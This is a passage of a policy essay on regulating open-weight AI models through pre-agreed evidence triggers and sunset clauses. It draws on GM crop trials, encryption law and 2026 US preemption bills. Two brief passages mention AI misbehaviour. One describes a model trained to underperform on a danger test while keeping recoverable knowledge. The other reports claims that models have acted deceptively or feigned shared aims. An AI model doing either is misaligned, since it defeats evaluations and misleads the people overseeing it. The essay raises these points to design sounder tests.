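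The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, and did about as well as ordinary models on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were far smaller than the best systems, so the results may not hold for those.

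EleutherAI and the institute didn't start from opposing predictions, so this wasn't an adversarial collaboration. But the work took effort and computing, and it addressed the fears of both camps. Open-model developers showed that they would work on the danger that most worries Amodei, and a government safety body helped make open models safer instead of arguing for their removal. Lakeshore and Juniper could build on it by adding to their 400-person test a group of volunteers who use a filtered model. Each side would first predict how much of the gap would remain.

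## Agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger a rule

The experiment that Lakeshore and Juniper agreed to run binds only those two and covers only one model, but a law has to cover models nobody has built yet. Legislators can handle this with a policy trigger, which is an observable event, named in advance, that causes a rule to start, tighten or end. People who disagree about whether the event will happen can still agree on what should follow if it does.

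### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a water company bans garden hoses whenever its reservoir falls below 40% of capacity. The water level is the indicator and 40% is the threshold. The company also has to say who reads the gauge, how soon after a low reading it will act, and what the ban covers. Finally, it needs a reverse trigger, a level at which the ban ends, say 60%. If the company refused to name one, gardeners could reasonably suspect that it wanted the ban regardless of the water level.

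The reverse trigger also gives advocates for AI rules their best chance to show good faith. Suppose two groups support the same limit on open-weight models, and someone proposes a clause that would end the limit if repeated tests found no added danger. An honest group wants the limit only if the danger is real, so it would lose almost nothing by accepting. The other group wants to protect a closed lab's sales and privately sees a 10% chance that the tests will ever find added danger. It has a strong reason to resist the clause, because it would expect a 90% chance of losing the limit.

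Supporters of open models show good faith by agreeing in advance to the threshold that would trigger a rule, because a company that would fight any limit has a reason never to name a result that would justify one. In July 2026 the signers of the open-weights letter named no such threshold, and Amodei named no result that would lift a limit.

### A trigger for open-weight models

Lakeshore and Juniper could turn their experiment into a proposed law. It would cover open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for presumed systemic risk under European law, so it would never apply to most university groups and startups. The test measures marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

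| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How much the model, with its refusals removed, raises the share of untrained volunteers who complete a harmless laboratory procedure that takes a weapon-maker's skills. The comparison group uses the internet and any open-weight model already public. |
| Threshold | A gap of 15 percentage points, with 200 volunteers in each group |
| Who measures | A laboratory chosen by a panel of five. Safety groups name two members, open-model developers name two, and those four choose the fifth. |
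| Deadline | 90 days after the developer hands over the weights. If the laboratory has no result by then, the developer may publish. |
| Response | The developer may sell access to the model but may not publish its weights until a changed version passes. |
| Reverse trigger | If two models in a row show a gap of 6 points or less, the 10^26 limit rises tenfold. Only the legislature can lower it again. |

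A developer could evade the rule by repeating the test until a result falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 15 points and a model really creates a gap of 20, a single test has about a 10% chance of measuring less than 15. With five attempts, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. The law should therefore require the laboratory to publish every result and pool them, so that the developer can't rely on one low result. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test while keeping knowledge that a little more training would bring back, so the laboratory needs permission to do that training itself.

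The safety camp could game it too, by pushing for a procedure that any chatbot makes easier and that has little to do with weapons. The panel should therefore approve the procedure before the developer hands over the model. The 90-day deadline limits how long a laboratory can stall, and it starts at the handover so that a developer can't use up the time by delaying.

The rule could also miss a real danger, because the comparison group's tools keep improving. If 10% of volunteers succeed with the internet alone and each of three new models raises the success rate by 10 points, 40% succeed with the third model, though no model beat the one before it by 15 points. The laboratory should therefore also measure each model against the internet alone. When that gap passes 15 points, withholding the newest model may achieve little, since the older ones are already on people's computers. The law could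 instead require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. The test would still not cover cyberattacks, or models that help trained biologists more than novices.

Finally, the rule could take effect by mistake. A model with a true gap of 10 points has about an 8% chance of a measured gap of 15 points or more. The developer could request a second test with 400 volunteers in each group, with the decision based on the combined result. This would cut the chance of a mistaken ban to below 1%.

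### Britain's trials of modified crops

The British government and the seed industry tried something similar from 1999. Companies wanted to sell beet, maize and oilseed rape (canola) genetically modified to survive powerful weedkillers. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, feared that killing more weeds would starve the insects and birds that depend on them. Ministers said a compulsory moratorium would break European law, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government delays GM crops* (1999). So they negotiated a voluntary one with SCIMAC, an industry body.

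Under the November 1999 deal, companies would not plant the crops widely until trials called the Farm Scale Evaluations were complete, and would seek no direct commercial benefit from the trial fields, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. They could plant only 20 to 25 fields of each crop a year. Brown (1999) reported in the Guardian that the deal ruled out commercial growing until at least spring 2003. In a news report republished by IATP, an American farm policy group, some campaigners called it a "fake moratorium" because they thought the government was keeping commercial growing possible while it tried to change public opinion.

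The government paid independent researchers to study the wildlife, and SCIMAC supplied the fields. According to edie's *Membership of GM scientific committee announced*, a scientific steering committee advised on the design, the statistics and the interpretation of the results, and its members included scientists from English Nature and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds. Two of the organizations that had raised the alarm therefore helped to oversee the test.

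The researchers fixed their hypothesis in advance. According to *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, they tested whether managing the modified varieties and managing comparable ordinary ones had the same effect on farmland wildlife. They planted half of each field with the modified crop and half with the ordinary one. Geoff Squire, one of the scientists, recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that they needed 60 to 75 sites per crop to distinguish an effect from the variation caused by weather and farming. They reached that number by using 20 to 25 fields per crop in each of three seasons. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003) published an analysis of the trials' statistical power in May, five months before the first results.

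The deal also contained part of a reverse trigger. The government expected the results for winter-sown rape in time for planting in autumn 2003, "should the null hypothesis be confirmed", according to Hansard (2002). The null hypothesis was that the two kinds of crop had the same effect. The wording is risky because researchers can fail to find a difference by studying too few fields. In the Lakeshore example, a test with 20 volunteers in each group would miss a true gap of 20 points about two times in three. A reverse trigger should require good evidence that the gap is small, which is why the proposal above fixes the number of volunteers.

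The first results came out in October 2003. The government decided what to do about them the following March.

| Crop | Effect of the modified crop on wildlife in and around the field | Government's decision, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Worse than the ordinary crop | Oppose growing it anywhere in the EU the way the trials had |
| Spring oilseed rape | Worse | The same |
| Maize | Better | Approve in principle, with conditions |

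The weedkillers caused the differences, and the genetic modification itself mattered little. Farmers spray ordinary beet and rape early, so later weeds survive and set seed. The weedkillers used on the modified crops killed those weeds too. Modified maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize because most farmers used atrazine on the ordinary crop, which left even fewer weeds alive. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told Parliament that the best and worst crops for wildlife were both ordinary ones (Hansard, 2004).

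### What each side did with results it disliked

Before the results appeared, Friends of the Earth argued in a report called "Science as a smokescreen?" that the trials might not detect serious damage, according to Plus' *GM trials come cropper*. The trials detected such damage for two of the three crops. In evidence to Parliament published by GMWatch, the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, then cited the results in calling for a ban on modified beet and rape, but called the maize results invalid.

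The complaint about maize had merit, even though it suited the people making it. The trials had compared modified maize with maize grown using atrazine, a herbicide the EU was phasing out. Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid on March 5, 2004 and asked for new trials, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Beckett approved the maize four days later. She replied that a new analysis by independent scientists, published in Nature that week, had dealt with the problem. The committee called the government's response "clearly unsatisfactory", Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision* reported. A leaked minute suggested that ministers had made up their minds before the committee published its report.

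Supporters of the crops were no more gracious. Some said farmers could protect weeds by adjusting their spraying, which the trials had not tested, and others attacked the science. Squire doubted farmers would adjust voluntarily, since they never had before. In a letter to the prime minister, 114 scientists deplored the hostile headlines, and Squire asked where they had been while protesters shouted at his colleagues in public meetings. He is not a neutral witness, but his irritation with both sides makes him more believable.

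The government did follow the results for beet and rape, even though this somewhat hurt an industry it wanted to encourage. For maize, it required farmers to grow the crop as in the trials or in some other way that did no harm, and required the company, Bayer, to study how weedkiller use on ordinary maize changed. Bayer withdrew the maize within weeks. By mid-April there was no realistic prospect of any commercial growing for years, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004). The winter rape results, due in 2003, came out in 2005.

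The trials answered a real question about wildlife but didn't end the dispute, partly because nobody had settled in advance how to respond to the results. While the trials were still running, the government announced that it would also hold a public debate and base its decision on more than the trial results, according to Just Food's *Public debate on GM crops before commercialisation, says Beckett*. The debate found little support for growing the crops soon. Conservatives then asked what the debate had been for if ministers were going to approve the maize anyway. Beckett correctly answered that nobody had meant it as a referendum, but it was too late for that to help.

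Any rule about marginal risk could run into a dispute like the one over atrazine. If a Chinese lab publishes a stronger open model while testers are evaluating an American one, the American developer will say that the comparison is out of date. The law should set a cutoff date for the tools the comparison group gets, and specify who decides whether later changes justify a new test.

### A trigger the government judges for itself

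Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, shows how opponents can react when they have no part in judging whether a rule's trigger has been met. The act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a messaging service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse images, even in private messages. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. They could comply only by checking messages on the user's phone before encryption, much as Apple had planned to check photos. Both services said they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption.

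In September 2023, weeks before the bill became law, the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, welcomed the statement but would have preferred it in the text of the law. WhatsApp's chief, Will Cathcart, repeated that scanning would destroy privacy. Michelle Donelan, the cabinet minister responsible, then said the government hadn't changed its policy and companies could develop the technology.

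Of the parts listed earlier, the statement had an indicator, accuracy, but left the threshold to the government. The law has the home secretary approve the accuracy standards and has Ofcom, or someone Ofcom appoints, decide which products meet them. Even a scanner that wrongly flags one message in 100,000 would flag 10,000 innocent messages in every billion scanned. A later minister could accept that error rate without breaking any promise in the law.

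Accuracy was also the wrong indicator for these opponents. They objected that any scanner, however accurate, gives a third party a way into private conversations. Like Apple's critics, they feared that a government could later change what the scanner looks for. There was also no agreed evidence that would trigger the power's removal, so if nobody ever builds a suitable scanner, Ofcom keeps the power and companies keep worrying about it.

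A more believable version would have put the condition in the law and defined "feasible" to include leaving other users' messages as secure as before. The Carnegie and Princeton encryption group had asked for something close to this in 2019. A panel that included cryptographers chosen by the messaging services could have judged whether the condition had been met. Ministers who sincerely thought the technology possible would have risked little by agreeing, while officials who only wanted the power would have had to give most of it up.

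### If-then proposals for AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, did much to popularize triggers for AI. He explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain protections in place or delay the model.

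Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a would-be attacker through building a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, might be that the model gives this person more than a 10% chance of success. A developer whose model crosses it could offer the model only in ways that stop determined attackers from getting the advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who can't do both shouldn't keep the model at all.

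He sees the device as a compromise between people who think the danger is close, who expect strong protections soon, and people who think it will never come, who expect to pay for little more than some tests. He sees a case for forbidding the open release of a model that crosses this tripwire, since users can strip out its protections. But he also writes that some risks might justify tighter security at closed labs without being large enough to justify giving up the benefits of open release.

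Testing whether a model has crossed the tripwire is the hard part. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which amateurs would try to build a real weapon with and without the model's help. Karnofsky lists substitutes, such as a harmless procedure of similar difficulty, or a trial in which a human expert plays a future model over chat to show where advice helps most. Most developers used simple question-and-answer tests, which are easier for a model than the real task. A model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic ran into this ambiguity before it dropped its promise to pause. A trigger therefore needs a harder test for models that pass the easy one.

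The US government has proposed a similar approach. In a July 2024 report on open-weight models, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out in the future. NTIA's *Recommendations* call for the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when a model crosses them.

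An appendix shows how this could work for weapons. One axis of a grid is the training a person would need to build a weapon with AI's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is where the person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local store. If building the weapon takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build it with legally unrestricted materials from a specialty supplier, the suggested responses are to restrict some models or the materials.

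Supporters of open models could accept much of this, since the grid covers controls on materials as well as on models and begins with a finding in their favor. But the agency offered the grid as an illustration and says officials "may or may not" recommend the listed responses. That wording protects neither open-model developers who fear that an official will act too early nor safety advocates who fear that nobody will act at all.

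Some researchers who are often skeptical of the safety camp have also asked for triggers. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, called for a blueprint that matches possible conditions in society to policy responses. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, noted that this closely resembled Karnofsky's commitments. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group developed the argument, pointing out that governments already use if-then rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy, and that such rules let people work together on a response even when they disagree about when evidence will arrive. They also recommended testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers, which would supply the evidence that triggers depend on.

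Neither version named a threshold. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, called the milestones in the 2024 version "unworkably vague" and worried that others could use such calls to stall. They also found that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had for-profit industry ties that the article didn't disclose. The 2025 version listed its authors' company ties, as the first should have.

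By 2026, some texts included specific numbers. Anthropic's draft federal bill set a threshold in casualties and dollars of damage, and let the government block a model that imminently risked crossing it. But nobody can count a model's victims before its release, so the rule would depend on which test results make such a harm "imminent". A clause naming those results, and others that would clear a model, would have told open-model developers much more about how the bill would affect them. OpenAI's framework also had a threshold, but the company began rewriting it as Astra approached.

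### When harm comes before evidence

Many people in the safety camp object that a trigger delays action until there is proof, and that the proof may be a disaster. Casper and colleagues support this objection with the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent years asking for more research before anyone acted. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". AI companies also produce much of the evidence about AI and decide what to release. And the fact that a system has never failed badly is weak evidence about whether it will cause a first disaster. Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall them.

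The best reply is to define the trigger as an early sign of danger rather than the harm itself. The NTIA report suggests watching closed models, since open ones tend to gain the same abilities later. It calls the gap between the two the "policymaking runway". Suppose the gap is nine months, testing takes three months, and developers need three more to adjust. If legislators start writing a rule after the test and take a year to finish, the rule arrives nine months too late. If they write it beforehand, it arrives with three months to spare. A trigger agreed in advance can therefore be faster than ordinary politics as well as fairer. But the gap may shrink, given that Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American systems, and if it fell to two months, even a rule written in advance would arrive late.

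Casper and colleagues offer a second reply. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it and what they must record. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection all produce evidence. On this view, a legislature would require reporting now and limit publication only if an agreed trigger were met.

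Open-model developers can reasonably object that a reporting rule burdens them with paperwork and makes it easier for officials to add stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of some unintended paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks, which is more plausible for a large lab than for a university group. They answer the second objection by saying that if reports do lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded people. That answer is much stronger with a reverse trigger, which would allow the same reports to loosen the rules too.

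A more basic problem is that people may not act when a trigger is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as that developers should pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share their aims. According to the post, models have since done this, or come close, and development continued. Nobody had signed such a commitment, so the example is better evidence that standards drift than that written promises fail. It also shows how easily a loose condition can be met by something most people don't regard as an emergency. An exact indicator helps with both problems because it leaves less room to argue about whether the condition has been met.

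### Whether fixing the test in advance wins trust

Scientists who preregister a study fix their test in advance, as partners in an adversarial collaboration do. This stops them from waiting to see the results and then choosing whichever analysis suits them. There is only weak evidence that preregistration makes audiences trust a result more, as advocates might hope.

Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, asked psychology researchers to rate their trust in an invented study of caffeine on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read that the scientist had preregistered the study by posting a detailed plan beforehand, some that a journal had reviewed and accepted the plan before the study began, and some that the paper mentioned no plan. The scientist was described as either a past collaborator or a stranger. A smaller pilot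 had strongly suggested that preregistration raises trust, but the full study was inconclusive. Many participants hadn't taken in the descriptions, so the team discarded 68% of the complete responses, which left 209 people, fewer than half the 480 it needed.

Costa, Inbar and Tannenbaum (2022) asked whether Americans find results more believable when a journal has accepted the study's plan in advance, and found no evidence that they do. Ordinary readers may not know why a plan matters, and if even professional researchers overlook one in a short description, mentioning it in a press release won't make the results much more believable.

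Both experiments tested whether people admire a procedure, and neither gave participants a stake in the result. The opponents in the crop trials had a stake, and they read the design closely enough to attack its statistics before the results came out. A published plan is useful to such readers because it limits what the other side can say later. If Lakeshore loses under a threshold it signed, Juniper can point to the signature. Lakeshore should therefore show the plan to Juniper's engineers and to legislative staff, and shouldn't expect the public to notice it.

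## Writing a rule that expires

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its expiry doesn't depend on officials accepting any evidence. A policy trigger ends a rule only when agreed evidence arrives, and critics may doubt that officials will ever accept it. Advocates who offer a sunset clause accept that they will have to defend their rule again in a few years.

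### Who has to win the next vote

Blocking a bill is easier than passing one. In the United States, a bill's supporters have to win over the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president. If a law is permanent, the people who want to repeal it need that same support. A sunset clause shifts the burden to the people who want to keep the law, because it expires unless they pass it again.

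Suppose that repealing or renewing a law takes three independent stages, and that whichever side has to act has a 60% chance of clearing each one. That side will clear all three about 22% of the time. Opponents of a permanent law would therefore fail in about 78% of their attempts to repeal it. If the same law had an expiry date, its supporters would fail to renew it about 78% of the time, and it would end even though neither side's arguments or popularity had changed.

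In practice, supporters of an expiring rule have advantages when it comes up for renewal. The deadline forces busy legislators to hold a vote, and by then agencies and companies have built their routines around the rule. But supporters still have to defend the rule's record, so offering an expiry date can be evidence of good faith. An honest advocate gives up little by making the offer, because they expect the rule to look useful after a few years. Someone who wants a lasting obstacle for competitors has more to fear from the record. The offer is weaker evidence when it comes from a party rich enough to win renewal whatever the record shows.

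### How long an expiring rule lasts

Suppose a rule has a three-year term and an 80% chance of renewal each time. It is certain to run for one term, has an 80% chance of a second, a 64% chance of a third, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the average number of terms:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

Such rules would last an average of five three-year terms, or 15 years, but 20% would end after three years, 49% would end within nine, and 11% would still be in force after 30.

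| Length of term | Average life if the chance of renewal is 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 years | 15 years | 60 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 200 years |

By the same formula, a permanent law that opponents had a 5% chance of repealing in any three-year period would last 60 years on average. So a three-year clause with an 80% chance of renewal greatly shortens the rule's expected life, but opponents should still plan for 15 years rather than three.

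The chance of renewal matters more than the length of the term, though people usually bargain over the length. A rule with a five-year term and a 95% chance of renewal each time lasts 100 years on average. Cutting the term to three years reduces that to 60 years, while making renewal harder, so that its chance falls to 80%, reduces it to 25.

### Deadlines that held and deadlines that didn't

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. Legislators can remove an expiry date as easily as they can extend it, so a temporary rule may never lapse. If a rule has a 20% chance of lapsing at each deadline, a 50% chance of another term and a 30% chance of becoming permanent, it has a 60% chance of eventually becoming permanent.

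Section 215, which let the FBI demand business records, was one of the two powers that kept an expiration date. The government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed this in 2013. The power lapsed briefly at its next deadline, in June 2015, before Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a final text, though investigators could keep using it in cases they had already opened.

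When Section 215 first came up for renewal in 2006, almost nobody outside the government could have known how officials would use it. Because the renewal kept an expiration date, reformers had a deadline to use once the facts came out. An advocate who wants to reassure critics should therefore promise not to try to make a rule permanent at its first renewal, when there is the least evidence about it.

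Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2024 a group of House Republicans blocked a five-year renewal. Their leaders cut the term to two years, and the House passed the bill two days later, so a shorter term can win votes from people who oppose a rule. When the two years ran out in April 2026, Congress still had not agreed on a long renewal and extended the power for short periods instead. Surveillance can also continue after the law expires, because a court approves it for up to a year at a time and those approvals stay valid until they run out.

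The European Union set a firmer date in 2021, when it gave messaging companies a temporary exemption from its privacy rules so they could keep voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse images. Lawmakers expected to replace the exemption with a permanent law by August 2024, but they couldn't agree on one and extended the exemption to April 2026. In between, the European Commission tried to review how the scanning was working, but companies had reported their results in such different ways that the Commission couldn't say whether the intrusion on privacy was proportionate. The exemption lapsed at the second deadline because the European Parliament and the member governments hadn't agreed on another extension.

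EU permits for genetically modified food and feed last ten years, but if a company applies for renewal in time, its permit continues until officials decide. That makes the limit a weak sunset clause. The seed company Monsanto applied in 2007 to renew the permit for its insect-resistant maize, MON810, and Spanish farmers were still planting it in the 2020s without a final decision on growing it. Campaigners against the crop might have thought the ten-year limit protected them, but the delay favored the company.

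### The trial in Stockholm

Stockholm's charge on drivers entering the city center is the best-measured case of a rule that ended on schedule before the public voted on it. Annika Billström, the city's mayor, had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce such a charge. Her Social Democrats then needed the Greens' support in the national parliament, and the Greens insisted on a trial. Because she had broken her first promise, opponents had good reason to suspect that the charge would not really be temporary.

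From January 3 to July 31, 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, then about $1.30 to $2.70, each time they entered or left the center on a weekday. Traffic in and out fell by about 22%. The city measured traffic, air quality and trade before and during the trial, and published the results before the vote. On July 31 the charge stopped, as promised, and most of the traffic came back.

About a third of residents supported the charge shortly before the trial. On September 17, 51% voted to keep it and 46% voted against, with the rest casting blank ballots. The charge returned permanently in August 2007, and by 2011 about 70% of residents supported it. Edinburgh held a vote on a similar charge in February 2005 without a trial first, and 74% of voters rejected it.

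The comparison is suggestive, but the two cities and their schemes differed in many ways, and Stockholm had also added bus services. The trial also didn't persuade everyone. Several surrounding towns, whose residents paid the charge but couldn't vote in the city's referendum, held their own polls, and most of their voters opposed it. A trial can show people that a rule is less of a burden than they feared, but it won't win over those who find it as bad as they expected.

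Drivers could also see the emptier streets, but a law meant to prevent a rare disaster has no such visible benefit. An expiring AI rule is therefore more likely to change minds about its burdens than about its benefits. After three years, open-model developers would know how many models the rule had blocked, how long tests took and what the paperwork cost. If those numbers were small, they would have less reason to fear that the rule was a ban in disguise.

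### Choosing what expires and what renewal requires

Lakeshore and Juniper could add an expiry date to their proposed testing rule for open-weight models. The table gives terms they might choose.

| Choice | Terms | Problem avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years, starting on the day the first laboratory can run the test | The term runs out before anyone has collected evidence |
| What expires | The power to stop a developer from publishing weights. The duty to report test results lasts two years longer. | A lapse also cuts off the information legislators need |
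| Who reviews | The government's audit office, with comments from the five-member panel that chose the laboratory | The agency that runs the rule grades itself |
| Data | Every test result, days of delay, cost to each developer, number of models withheld, and serious incidents, in a format fixed before the law takes effect | Reviewers can't compare the figures |
| Timing | The review comes out nine months before expiry | Legislators vote without reading it |
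| Renewal | A recorded vote on a separate bill, for three years at most | Leaders slip a permanent version into a spending bill |
| If nobody acts | The limit ends, and developers may publish | Delay extends the rule |

The two groups could also keep the reverse trigger from their earlier proposal, which loosens the rule as soon as the tests justify it.

A legislature can't prevent a later one from ignoring the renewal terms. Lakeshore can add its own promise, backed by a deposit, to oppose any renewal that legislators attach to another bill. Juniper would then have some protection even if Congress renewed the rule that way.

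A law can also grant a lasting power but make each use of it expire. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would end after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. Keeping a model suspended for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. At an administrative hearing, the secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

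According to the same summary, the regulator could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. The summary mentions no authority to lower them. Raising them would exempt more developers, so this partly answers the critic who feared that a regulator "could move the thresholds", though Congress could still lower them.

### The three-year limit on preemption

Preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law, has been the hardest part of the American AI debate to settle, and its supporters have twice tried to make it acceptable with a time limit. In 2025 they put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a budget bill. Dario Amodei objected in an op-ed that AI might change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. He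 also complained that states would be unable to act and would have no national policy as a backstop.

Senators then offered to halve the freeze on state rules to five years. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had cosponsored this compromise, turned against it because big technology companies could keep exploiting children and artists until Congress passed its own protections, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the freeze. The shorter term had not addressed the main complaint, that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them.

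Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 freeze, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could attack computer networks (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). They published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

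This was a much smaller demand than the 2025 freeze. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the earlier proposal would have covered most state rules on AI models and automated decisions, while the new one did not touch state laws on how companies offer and use AI. Yet safety groups rejected it on the day it appeared. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

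Some of this may have been reactive devaluation, since Obernolte had backed the freeze a year earlier. But opponents also objected to the text. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, argued in a letter to Senate leaders that companies could describe almost any rule on how AI behaves as a rule on its development. It cited a California bill to protect children from risky chatbots. Critics of that bill had claimed it would force them to change how they trained their models. The group worried most that the threat of lawsuits would stop states from using laws that might well survive in court.

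A few commentators thought the clause would override only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and similar future laws. Bullock, who works on AI safety law, thought a court would probably not read it that narrowly. He considered the phrase "specifically regulating" relatively narrow, but no earlier preemption law had used it, so courts had no firm precedent for interpreting it. He also thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only the state laws for which it offered a replacement.

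Obernolte and Trahan's next version partly tested that prediction. The FRONTIER Act barred states only from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It preserved state laws protecting minors and laws on the use of AI, but it also dropped the three-year limit. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, Trahan's office reported that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now backed the bill. The office had good reason to publicize this, but the group's change of position was public. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, also credited the narrower preemption.

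| Version | What states could not do | For how long | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Enforce most laws regulating AI | Ten years, then five | The Senate struck it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Three years | Safety and consumer groups opposed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic-risk policy | No end date | Public Knowledge backed it, while ARI wanted changes |
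| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Nothing, if the state law is stronger | Not applicable | Obernolte is not formally a sponsor |

A narrower, permanent clause won over groups that a time limit hadn't. Others still objected to permanence. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the bill had no sunset on preemption, "permanently tying the hands of states". In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was very reluctant to accept permanent preemption and would need a lot in return.

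ARI acknowledged the improvements in the new text, and the missing three-year limit was a new fault. A supporter of the bill could still accuse ARI of rejecting a three-year limit in June and then complaining in July that it was gone. ARI could have avoided this accusation by publishing in June the terms on which it would accept preemption, including how long it could last.

By December the sponsors had dropped preemption of stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither Trahan's revised bill nor its two main rivals contained it, and called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, was the only one with a Republican sponsor, so dropping preemption doesn't automatically cost a bill all Republican support.

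### Why the end date reassured nobody

In the June draft, the end date applied to the part of the bill that safety groups opposed. An AI company that cared only about escaping state laws would gladly have taken three years of relief if it couldn't get ten, so safety groups could infer little about the sponsors' or the companies' motives from their accepting the limit. A sunset clause is a stronger signal when it ends a rule that the person offering it wants to keep.

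Three years is also a long time in AI. Bullock thought the technology might have extremely serious consequences for national security within two years. If so, the freeze could cover the years when states most needed to act and expire too late to help.

The replacement might also have arrived late. The draft gave large developers a year to hire their first auditor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the three-year freeze began as soon as the law passed, up to a third of it would go by without federal audits. ARI thought the auditing market in the July bill would take years to set up, while preemption would begin at once. If setup took two years, states under a three-year freeze would have the promised replacement for only one year.

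A better offer would tie preemption to the federal duties. Federal law would preempt state audit laws only once licensed federal auditors were at work, and only on the subjects those auditors cover. The duties and the preemption would expire on the same day. Companies that wanted a single national rulebook would have to support renewing the duties too, because otherwise the state laws would come back. An industry that wanted preemption alone would refuse this bargain, so accepting it would be evidence of good faith.

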